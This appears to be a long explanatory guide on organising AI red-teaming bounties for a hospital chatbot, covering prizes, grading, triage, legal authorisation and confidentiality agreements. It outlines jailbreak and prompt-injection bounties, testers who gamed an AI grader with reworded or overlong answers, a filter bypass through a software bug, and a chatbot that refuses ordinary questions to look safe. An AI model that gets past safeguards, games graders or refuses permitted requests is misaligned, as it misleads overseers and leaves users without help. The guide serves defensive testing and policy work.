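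A test with a narrow scope gives a clearer result but covers less. In Anthropic's invited bounty, testers answered the easiest of the ten questions in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. The same filters could have looked much better or worse with a different set of ten questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. For the hospital, those might concern another patient's test results or a medicine someone wants without a prescription.

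The British agencies also advise sponsors to deal with known weaknesses before launch. Otherwise, the hospital may pay 40 people to report problems it already knows about, such as the chatbot giving out the wrong visiting hours.

### What counts as a success

Anthropic's invited bounty used an AI model to grade the answers. The grader checked each answer against a list of details that an unprotected model would normally supply, and an answer counted if it earned at least half of that model's score. Some testers reworded questions until they sounded innocent. Others got very long answers, which matched items on the list because of their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these testers had mainly exploited the grading rather than beaten the filters.

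The hospital would have the same trouble if it paid for any answer with a wrong number in it. It would do better to pay for outcomes. These could be a changed appointment in another patient's invented record for the booking tool, and an answer that a pharmacist considers unsafe for the patient the tester described for medical advice. The HackerOne contest also judged outcomes, so the organisers accepted working attacks on its hardest challenge from some teams that hadn't used a feature the designers had expected them to exploit.

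Refusing a legitimate request should count as a failure too. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) take this view in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written for Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, and their tests look for such refusals. If the hospital pays only for harmful answers, its developers could get a perfect result by making the chatbot refuse almost everything. The hospital could discourage this by offering a smaller prize to testers who show that the chatbot won't answer a reasonable question about paracetamol.

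### Prizes and duration

The agent competition divided $171,800 among prizes for several achievements, including the total number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a target. The organisers used several leaderboards to encourage a mix of strategies. A prize for quantity encourages testers to repeat an easy trick wherever it works, and a prize for speed favours tricks they already know. A prize for the first break gives them a reason to try targets that others have avoided.

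Anthropic's February challenge offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass every level with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to do it using different jailbreaks. The larger prize encouraged participants to look for a general method instead of solving each level separately. When only the first winner gets a prize, everybody else may stop once someone has claimed it. The two advertised prizes add up to $30,000, but Anthropic paid $55,000, so some winners must have received more than those terms promised.

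Payment by result can also mean low pay. Anthropic's invited bounty paid testers $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. Over the estimated 4,720 hours, the rest comes to about $20 an hour, a fifth of the hourly rate most of GPT-4's outside testers earned. The 183 active testers sent only 113 reports, so at least 70 of them probably earned no prize.

The hospital could pay for each distinct flaw according to its severity, with a bonus for the first serious flaw found in each feature and each language. The bonus would draw some testers away from the English-language chat window, where most would otherwise start.

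The length of a contest matters because crowd testers fit the work around their jobs. In the HackerOne contest, the median team solved its first challenge within 20 minutes of opening one. But nearly a third of the active teams (68 of 217) solved their first challenge more than a day after the contest began, mostly because they started late, so a one-day contest would have ended before they solved any.

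Longer tests need something new to keep participants interested. The agent competition released new targets in four weekly waves. Gray Swan used weekly releases again when it relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a challenge on prompt injection, due to run until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prize money. Kahn's article appeared on launch day, before there were any results.

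Waves would also let the hospital update the chatbot between rounds, but a new version could look worse than the old one just because testers had had more practice. OpenAI's o3 model joined the agent competition late, after testers had practised on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate.

### Reports and judges

A good report lets someone else reproduce the failure. Under Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its public security bounty, each report should include reproducible steps and cover one flaw, unless showing the harm requires combining several. The British agencies recommend unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. The hospital's platform could automatically attach the conversation, the chatbot's version and the invented patient's record. Testers would then only need to explain what went wrong, who could be hurt and how many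 times they had tried.

The number of tries is easy to forget. A tester who succeeds once in 200 tries has found something very different from one who succeeds every time, but their successful conversations may look identical.

Feedback affects what testers send next. In most of Anthropic's invited bounty, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Anthropic considers this a severe test, because a real attacker without scientific training wouldn't know which answers were good. The feedback may also have taught some testers to write answers that suit the grader. The hospital could tell testers immediately whether they have changed an appointment, since that is a fact, but keep the pharmacists' scoring notes private until the test ends.

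Sponsors usually have to automate some of the judging because testers submit so many attempts. In the agent competition, AI systems made the first decision, and testers could appeal to experts at the AI Security Institute. Scale AI has its graders score a request before they read the model's reply, because the same request looks more malicious after a dangerous reply and less malicious after a harmless one.

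Many bounties have no independent appeal. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that AI developers grade reports about their own models by unpublished rules and have a reason to understate their seriousness. They propose published rules and appeals to an independent expert. They also have an interest, because Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks to developers and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for them, but the conflict they describe is real. The hospital could remove it at very little cost by giving testers the scoring rules at the start and paying a pharmacist from another hospital to hear appeals.

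### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies keep their paid bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks separate from their public programmes. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a standing private programme in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It vets applicants and has them sign an NDA. The NDA described in OpenAI's April application page, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

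Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The top reward was $15,000 in 2024 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, $25,000 in the 2025 round. Testers sign an NDA. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it.

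The paid public programmes exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that the company must be able to address the problem through clear steps, and that testers may attack only test accounts they own. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised the top payment in its separate bounty for conventional security flaws to that amount in November.

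| Programme | Who may take part | What it accepts | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Vetted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge; $50,000, less for partial success | NDA |
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on set biological questions; up to $35,000 each | NDA |
| OpenAI, safety | Public | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | No NDA in the announcement |
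| Anthropic, security | Public | Flaws in code and infrastructure; no jailbreaks | Tester may publish once Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | Jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from its Claude Fable 5 model; unpaid | No NDA; tester agrees the timing of publication |

Small changes in such rules can change the result. OpenAI's September 2025 biology bounty required one prompt to get answers to ten questions, and the April 2026 version required five. Suppose a prompt gets an answer to any one question 80% of the time, independently of the others. In a single run, it would get all ten answers 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵). More winners under the newer rule would therefore not necessarily mean weaker safeguards.

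### Sorting 3,000 reports

Triage means sorting reports by whether they are valid, whether someone has already sent them and how serious they are. It can easily cost more than the prizes. Suppose 200 active testers send the hospital 15 reports each, or 3,000 in all. At 20 minutes per report, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours. If a reviewer first spends two minutes on every report and can reject half of them, the quick check takes 100 hours and the full review of the remaining 1,500 takes 500. Three people working 35 hours a week would need almost six weeks to complete those 600 hours.

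A two-minute check saves time if it removes more than a tenth of the reports, but it can also reject reports of real flaws. The hospital could look for such mistakes by fully reviewing 150 of the 1,500 rejected reports, chosen at random, which would take another 50 hours. If 2% of the rejected reports were valid, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Fifteen reports each is only an assumption. Anthropic's invited testers sent fewer than one each on average, because every report had to tackle ten hard questions. A hospital that accepts any kind of mistake will get many more, especially since testers can now have an AI model write them. Anthropic's security bounty may close false or purely theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI, and it requires testers to check each flaw and send a working demonstration. In an article abstract posted in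 Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway argues that AI is upsetting the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.

Neither source gives the number of AI-written reports, so the scale of the problem is uncertain. But if only 20 of the hospital's testers used a model to send 200 reports each, the two-minute checks would take 133 hours. The hospital could limit each tester to five unreviewed reports at a time and raise the limit for testers whose reports prove valid. It shouldn't reject a report just because AI helped write it, since a tester with a real finding may have weak English.

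Gray Swan faces a similar problem with testers who use AI agents to carry out attacks. It requires a human to direct each agent and bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

**Reproducing the failure.** Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 10% of identical conversations. A reviewer who repeats the conversation three times has a 73% chance (0.9³) of never seeing the failure, and may reject a valid report. With 30 repeats, that chance falls to about 4%. Each repeat should use the same version, instructions and patient record, because changing any of them could hide the failure.

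OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This excludes flukes, but a reviewer who tried an attack ten times would see fewer than five successes 38% of the time, even if the attack works exactly half the time. The threshold would be far too high for medical errors. If 1,000 patients a day asked a question that the application answers with a wrong dose in one conversation out of 100, about ten patients a day would be given a wrong dose. The hospital should accept reports of rare failures when the harm is serious.

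**Removing duplicates.** Anthropic's security bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it pays once for several flaws with the same cause. This saves money but encourages testers to report quickly instead of investigating thoroughly. Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw takes judgement. If one tester cancels a patient's appointment by claiming to be her husband and another does so by claiming to be her sister, both reports have the same cause, a missing identity check. But two reports of wrong doses may have different causes.

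After grouping the duplicates, the hospital can use them to estimate how many flaws the testers missed. Suppose half of the testers find 40 distinct flaws, the other half find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's flaws, so its 30 may be about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 60. The testers have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. This is probably an underestimate, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

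**Grading severity.** Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. The level depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could discover it. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it, which is a sensible safeguard when a company grades its own product.

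Scale AI's reviewers also consider the user's request when they rate a finding. They rate working attack code as medium if the user asked to check their own software, but critical if the user named a target. For medical errors, the hospital should instead give higher ratings to findings that come from innocent requests. A wrong dose matters more if an ordinary patient can get it with one plain question than if a tester needed 40 devious messages.

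**Retesting after a fix.** The hospital should rerun the original conversation, then reworded versions of it, because a filter may block only the exact phrases in the report. If the failure originally appeared in 1% of conversations, the hospital would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the fix had reduced the rate. Reviewers should also check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions on the same subject. The tester who found the flaw is well suited to trying to get around the fix, and the hospital should pay for that time whether or not the attempt succeeds.

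The fault is sometimes in a different part of the system from the one a tester's report suggests. One tester in Anthropic's invited bounty seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Investigation showed that the filter had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but a bug in the surrounding software then let through up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text), so retraining the filter would not have fixed the problem.

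## Giving testers legal permission to attack the system

The hospital's testers need its permission before they send any hostile messages, and an NDA doesn't give it. A tester who honors the NDA can still break the chatbot's terms of use, or commit a crime, by opening another patient's record. If the hospital's lawyers later decided that she had gone too far, she would need written proof that the hospital had agreed to the attack.

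### Contracts, computer crime and copyright

Testers' most likely legal problem is breach of contract. AI companies' terms of service usually forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which is a large part of a tester's job. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) documents such bans in the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms, or sue them.

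The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on computer misuse, allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits against anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. How it applies to attacks made by typing sentences is unsettled. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to see. Under that reading, a tester who persuades a public chatbot to write a limerick has probably not broken the Act, but one who gets it to open a stranger's file may have. The hospital's testers run the greater risk because it wants them to go after other patients' files.

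Longpre and colleagues point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the Act for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department's definition covers testing for a security flaw or vulnerability, which may not include testing whether an AI application gives the wrong dose of paracetamol. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

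In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised unless someone entitled to control it has consented, and the Act as passed in 1990 contained no defence for good-faith research. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally breach a security measure without the right to do so, but states may exempt minor cases, so the details vary by country. A crowd of 200 testers may be subject to a dozen of these laws. The hospital can't study them all, but under any of them a tester's best protection is consent from whoever controls the system.

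Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software can be copyrighted, so a tester who bypasses its access controls might violate the section without copying anything.

### The exemption that researchers didn't get

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to let researchers look for bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and two other organisations wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Groups representing app makers, copyright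 owners and the companies behind DVD encryption opposed the exemption, partly because they thought it far too broad.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is valuable but recommends refusal, on the ground that section 1201 was not what stood in its way. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, went through the barriers that researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A password is a genuine access control. But a banned researcher who opens a new account and logs in with valid details has not circumvented it, and most district courts that have considered the point agree.
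- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who programs a delay between requests is complying with the limit.
- **Safeguards against harmful output.** An almost endless variety of messages gets past a model's filters in ordinary use, so the filters don't control access in the sense the law requires. The software also appears to process a jailbreak like any other message.

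Perlmutter concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service and their power to close accounts. One of the researchers' examples supported her. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced protected images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, had written that such bans soon cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that they had cited nothing to support this.

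The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the recommendation differed from the one made by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register has to consult.

The refusal is reassuring for testers who only type clever messages, because the office doubted that a section 1201 claim against them would succeed. But the office called parts of the evidence thin, and a court could disagree. Perlmutter also warned that hacking a login system could fall under section 1201, and the hospital's security testers will certainly try the login page. The statute defines circumvention as something done "without the authority of the copyright owner", so the hospital can avoid this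 problem by authorizing tests of software it owns, but it can't authorize tests of the supplier's software.

The exemptions last three years, according to the Federal Register (2024), so the next set is due in October 2027 unless Congress acts sooner. The last round opened in June 2023, and on the same timetable petitioners would file in the summer of 2026. Perlmutter invited researchers to apply again if they could show that section 1201 itself was causing the harm. In January 2026, HackerOne still listed an exemption for AI research among the recommendations it supported.

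### Two safe harbours

If contracts and closed accounts are the main obstacle, the companies can remove it themselves. Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI developers make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws. The developer would treat their work as authorised under the computer misuse statute, make no section 1201 claims against them and waive conflicting terms of service. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offer an appeal to those it suspended by mistake and restore their access.

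In return, the researchers would stay within the agreed systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for a fixed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

The proposal was based on a review of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account, and left out jailbreaks and harmful output. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process for suspended accounts. They knew of cases where those three and Anthropic had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers.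 OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, though its exact scope remained unclear.

Some of the evidence on how researchers behaved is weaker because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They reported that people avoided the more dangerous attacks for fear of the consequences. The authors admit that this sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. It therefore can't show how much research the terms prevented, and it may well understate the problem.

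A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), which shares six authors with the earlier work, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. A Stanford HAI summary adds that companies' policies didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

By 2026 some policies had loosened. OpenAI now accepts reports of safety problems that are not security flaws, and Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone. But each permission applies only to a particular programme and its targets. CyberScoop reported early that year that Anthropic's general disclosure policy covers testing whose "sole purpose" is to find a reportable vulnerability, and that the company asks researchers to do no more than they need to prove it exists. A pharmacist who wanted to compare how often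 five chatbots recommend a dangerous dose would still have to read five sets of rules, and might find that none of them covered her work.

### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Developers have a reason to hesitate before promising not to act against researchers, because a criminal caught extracting instructions for a cyberattack can then claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the safe harbour would give such a criminal no new protection, because it depends on what people do rather than who they say they are. Somebody who breaks the law, or keeps a flaw secret in order to exploit it, doesn't qualify, and a court can later examine their conduct.

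Protection from lawsuits doesn't stop a developer from suspending a tester's account. During an attack, the developer may have to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account without knowing who is behind it. If it waits for proof of bad faith, it may give an attacker a lot of harmful material. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is telling researchers from attackers without burdening developers much, and they suggest two approaches. Universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a developer could suspend accounts first and offer a fair appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

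Vetting suits planned studies at large institutions, but it could exclude the talented amateurs that open contests attract. Anyone can appeal, but only after their work has been interrupted. A sponsor that commissions a test avoids most of this difficulty because it knows which accounts belong to testers.

### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne (2026) launched a ready-made legal safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. Under the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a sponsor treats good-faith AI research on its own systems as authorised, waives any terms of service that would prevent the research, and promises not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical protections. If somebody else takes legal action against a researcher, the sponsor will state on request that the research was in good faith, as far as it has the information.

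The definition of good faith includes looking for an "unintended outcome", which would cover the wrong dose that may fall outside the Justice Department's policy. The definition is likely to exclude people who demand payment before revealing a finding, take sensitive data or copy the system to build a competitor. HackerOne adds that a sponsor shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively. That is better than the policies that Longpre and colleagues criticised. It is also better than a clause in IBM's (2025) safe harbour policy that requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM", since a company might regard an embarrassing finding as harm to itself.

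The statement still leaves gaps. It covers research that testers report while the programme is active, so a tester who spends a week on an attack and finds nothing to report might wonder whether it protects her. The hospital could fix this by adding a sentence that covers unsuccessful attempts. The statement also doesn't promise to keep accounts open, so it provides a legal safe harbour but not a technical one.

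A sponsor cannot waive another company's rights, so the AI statement excludes other companies' systems. Its older counterpart for ordinary software, HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, does the same, as does the disclose.io project's template, *Safe Harbor*. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives its testers a little more protection by passing details of a report to an affected company only after that company has promised not to take legal action against the tester. A sponsor also cannot decide what a prosecutor does. Its consent helps against a charge of unauthorised access, but not where the material itself is illegal, as some images are.

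It isn't clear how many sponsors have adopted the AI version. HackerOne's launch announcement names customers such as Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs, but a company can buy HackerOne's services without adopting the safe harbour. Adopters show a badge on their programme pages, so a tester can check before starting.

### The authorisation letter

A safe harbour covers good-faith work in general, but it doesn't specify which computers testers may attack or when. On HackerOne's platform, adopting one leaves the programme's scope unchanged. The hospital therefore needs a separate letter listing the computers and dates. Someone with the power to bind the hospital should sign it, which may rule out the chatbot's project manager. The letter should also name the testers or their employer and override the chatbot's ordinary terms of use.

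| Item | What the hospital could write | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The test copy of the chatbot and its booking tool, at one web address; not the live chatbot or staff email | A tester follows a link into the real appointment system |
| Accounts | Two invented patients for each tester, and no other accounts | Security staff mistake a tester for a criminal, or the reverse |
| Dates | 9 a.m. on 2 November to 5 p.m. on 20 November, with the time zone | A tester carries on after the hospital has stopped watching |
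| Permitted methods | Hostile messages, uploaded documents, and scripts that send up to ten messages a minute; no flooding the server and no tricking staff by telephone | A tester treats a receptionist as part of the system |
| Excluded data | Real patients' records, staff passwords and anything belonging to another company | A tester copies real records to prove a point |
| Stop conditions | Stop and call if a record looks real, or if the test slows a live service | A small accident gets worse while the tester investigates |
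| Contact | A telephone number that somebody answers throughout the test, and a named person who can rule on doubtful cases | A tester has to guess |

The row on accounts follows common practice. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* require testers to use accounts they own when trying to bypass access controls. With two invented patients, a tester can log in as one and try to read the other's results without involving a real patient.

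The letter could also help the hospital. HackerOne argues that a clear statement of authorisation may help to distinguish a test from a data breach that an organisation has to report under some privacy laws. This isn't certain, so if a tester reached a real patient's record, the hospital would still need its lawyers' advice, whatever the letter allowed.

### Permission from the supplier and the host

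The hospital owns only part of its chatbot. It rents the model from one company and probably the servers from another, and each company has its own terms of service.

Suppose the hospital forgets to ask the model's supplier for permission. All 212 testers reach the model through the hospital's account, and if each sends 30 hostile messages a day, the supplier sees 6,360 apparent attacks a day from one customer. Its monitoring software suspends the account. Every tester has to stop, and so does any other hospital service that uses the same account, such as a tool that drafts discharge letters. If the supplier takes three working days to restore access and the 12 specialists charge $100 an hour for eight-hour days, the hospital pays $28,800 for them to wait. The supplier could also claim that the hospital had broken its contract, and it might take legal action against the testers, since the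 hospital's promise not to sue them doesn't bind the supplier.

Suppose the supplier has agreed but nobody has told the hosting company. If all 212 testers ran scripts at the permitted ten messages a minute, the servers would receive 2,120 messages a minute. The host might mistake this for an attempt to knock the service offline and block the traffic. It would be worse if the chatbot shared a machine with other customers' software, because a tester who broke out of the hospital's part could read, for example, a law firm's files. The hospital cannot authorise that, so the tester would again risk a charge of computer misuse.

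During the copyright proceeding, HackerOne raised the opposite gap, where a model's owner welcomes research but the organisations that deploy the model have not agreed to it. The Copyright Office found no evidence to support this concern, but both gaps mean that a tester who attacks the whole chatbot needs consent from everyone who controls part of it.

Some hosting companies publish standing rules for customers who want to test their own systems, so the hospital may already have part of the permission it needs. It should check whether the rules allow outside testers and automated attacks. The supplier's consent should identify the hospital's account, the dates and the kinds of attack, and name somebody who can lift a mistaken suspension within an hour or so. The hospital should also open a separate account for the test, so that a suspension can't interrupt services patients are using. It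 should attach copies of both consents to the authorisation letter so that testers can read them.

A supplier may refuse permission for all attacks, or only for attempts to get instructions for weapons. The hospital then has to remove the refused attacks from the permission letter. Clinicians can still ask ordinary questions about medicines and check the answers, which shouldn't breach anyone's terms.

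The hospital should also promise to pay any tester's legal costs if another company sues the tester for work the letter allowed. A testing firm can negotiate for this itself and may carry insurance, but a crowd tester hoping to win a few hundred dollars probably can't afford a lawyer.

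## Writing the confidentiality agreement

The permission letter protects testers from the hospital. The hospital needs an NDA because a tester could otherwise post a working attack online before anyone had fixed the flaw. But an NDA can also silence a tester who has good reason to warn a regulator, so its wording matters to patients as well as to the people who sign it.

Few confidentiality agreements for testing AI are public. In November 2025, OpenAI published three passages from its agreements with outside organisations that assess its models before release. Two call the outside organisation the "Supplier". The third calls it the "Receiving Party" and treats publication differently, so it evidently comes from another agreement. The full contracts may include exceptions that OpenAI didn't publish. A hospital might copy these passages and replace OpenAI's name with its own, so it should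 know what each clause would do.

### What the tester has to keep secret

One Supplier passage starts by treating as confidential anything about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers or research that the Supplier learns through the work. A hospital that copied this wouldn't have to label every confidential document. But its tester would have to keep the project manager's name as secret as the chatbot's hidden instructions, and guess which harmless remarks could get her into trouble. The hospital could instead list what it needs to protect, such as the chatbot's instructions and code, unreleased features, security details and patient data.

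The same passage makes the Supplier's work product confidential. For a tester, that would probably mean her messages to the chatbot, her notes and her conclusions. The sponsor then controls every finding, even one that reveals none of its secrets. A pharmacist who asked an ordinary question and got a wrong dose couldn't mention it to a colleague. A narrower clause would cover only unfixed flaws and the details needed to reproduce them, and leave testers free to discuss their methods.

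The terms of the agreement are confidential too. If testers can't compare fees, the sponsor can bargain harder with the next tester. But a tester also can't tell readers that the sponsor had to approve her report, which they would want to know before trusting it. The sponsor could keep the fees secret but let testers disclose who paid them and how much control the sponsor had.

The other Supplier passage adds models that OpenAI hasn't released, their outputs, and any work product that the Supplier creates or discovers by using them. This restriction depends on whether the model is public on the day the Supplier proposes to publish, so a launch can lift it. But the definition includes individual "versions and snapshots" of a model, so findings from an early version that the developer replaces before launch could stay secret permanently. This is fair if the developer has fixed the fault that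 the Supplier found, because no customer will encounter it. If the fault is still there after launch, the clause mainly protects the developer from embarrassment, and a narrower clause would let the Supplier publish the finding.

### What the tester may do with it

The Supplier may use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI. A similar clause would stop a consultant from taking the hospital's plans to a rival. Read strictly, it would also stop her from using a new kind of attack in her next job, even though she is unlikely to forget it. The hospital could let testers reuse general skills and techniques, but not its secrets.

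Both agreements exempt information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that somebody else was entitled to pass on. The Receiving Party passage also exempts information developed independently by people with no access to the secrets. Suppose one employee of a testing firm finds a jailbreak in the unreleased chatbot, and a colleague who has never heard of the project later finds it in the public version. The Receiving Party passage would let the firm use the colleague's finding. The Supplier passage has no such exception, so the firm would have to argue that the finding had nothing to do with its work for the hospital.

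In both agreements, testers have to prove that they already had the information. Before she first logs in, a tester can write a dated list of the attacks she already knows. Attaching the list to the NDA would be safer still, because nobody could dispute it later.

### Approval before publication

The Supplier may use its work product for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially. OpenAI has to approve each publication in writing, even if the model is already public. The Receiving Party passage, however, lets researchers publish results from the public version without approval, as long as the publication is academic or noncommercial. A Supplier and a Receiving Party could therefore run the same test on the same public model, and only the Supplier would need OpenAI's permission to publish.

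OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after such a review. These examples show that assessors can get approval, but not how often OpenAI refuses it or what it removes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025) that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, although it shows evaluators its summaries before publishing them. Evaluators and AI companies were still arguing over this kind of control in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

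A sponsor has good reasons to read a report before publication. It might spot a real patient's name in a screenshot. But if the review clause has no deadline, the sponsor can block the report by never answering. The hospital's agreement could give it 14 days to reply, treat silence as consent, and list the only things it may remove. The agreement could also let the hospital correct facts, but not conclusions.

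The hospital should not add a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise. It is broader than an NDA because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 because he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The clause would make even less sense for a tester, because her job is to criticise the product.

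### When the secrecy ends

The Receiving Party passage ends most secrecy two years after the information is disclosed, counted separately for each item. If the hospital showed a tester the chatbot's instructions on 2 November 2026 and a list of planned features on 16 November, she could discuss the instructions from 2 November 2028 and the features from 16 November 2028. This works well for documents that a sponsor hands over, but the start date is less clear for a flaw that the tester discovers herself. The hospital should therefore count the two years from the day she reports the flaw.

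Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Roughly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. This lets the sponsor protect its most valuable information indefinitely. After two years, though, the tester has to judge whether each item is still a trade secret, and she may be sued if she is wrong. The hospital could list its trade secrets in an appendix and agree that flaws in the chatbot are not among them.

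The Supplier passages have no end date, though the full contracts may set one. Even two years is a long time for a chatbot, because by then the hospital will probably have replaced the version she tested, and few people will care what was wrong with it. The hospital could release testers once it has fixed a flaw, and set a final date in case it never does.

### Disclosure required by law

A court might order a tester to hand over her notes, for example if an injured patient sues the hospital. The Receiving Party passage lets her comply, provided she tries to limit the disclosure and seeks confidential treatment or a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence. She must also let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. These terms let the sponsor defend its secrets, but the tester may have to pay a lawyer to help it. The hospital should cover that cost, and its agreement should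 not require her to involve the hospital when an investigator has told her to keep the inquiry secret.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require registered evaluators of the largest developers to report certain imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The clause would permit such a report, since the law would require it. But three days leaves little time to argue about confidential treatment, so evaluators would need an NDA that lets them report before that is settled. The bill is an early draft and would not apply to the hospital's testers.

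### Reports that no law requires

None of OpenAI's three passages expressly lets a tester contact a regulator on her own initiative. An exception for disclosures required by law is little help if no law requires her to report a dangerous chatbot. On a strict reading of the Supplier passage, she couldn't show the agreement to her lawyer, because its terms are confidential. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA that strictly, but a tester shouldn't have to rely on that.

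An unclear clause can deter people even if the sponsor never meant it to. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's NDAs for staff seemed to require permission before they took concerns to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. The hospital could avoid a similar argument by adding a paragraph like this:

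> You may report a danger or a suspected crime to any regulator or to the police, answer their questions, and take legal advice. You may show them any confidential information they need. You do not have to ask or tell the hospital first, and it will not penalise you. Nothing in this agreement limits rights that whistleblower laws give you.

A separate sentence should let testers speak to a therapist about the work. The hospital should also check its contract with the model's supplier, because it can't waive the supplier's right to secrecy.

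The exception could expose the hospital to an investigation that finds nothing wrong, if a tester misunderstands what she saw. But a regulator can look into her report without publishing an attack that still works, and the exception doesn't cover reports to journalists.

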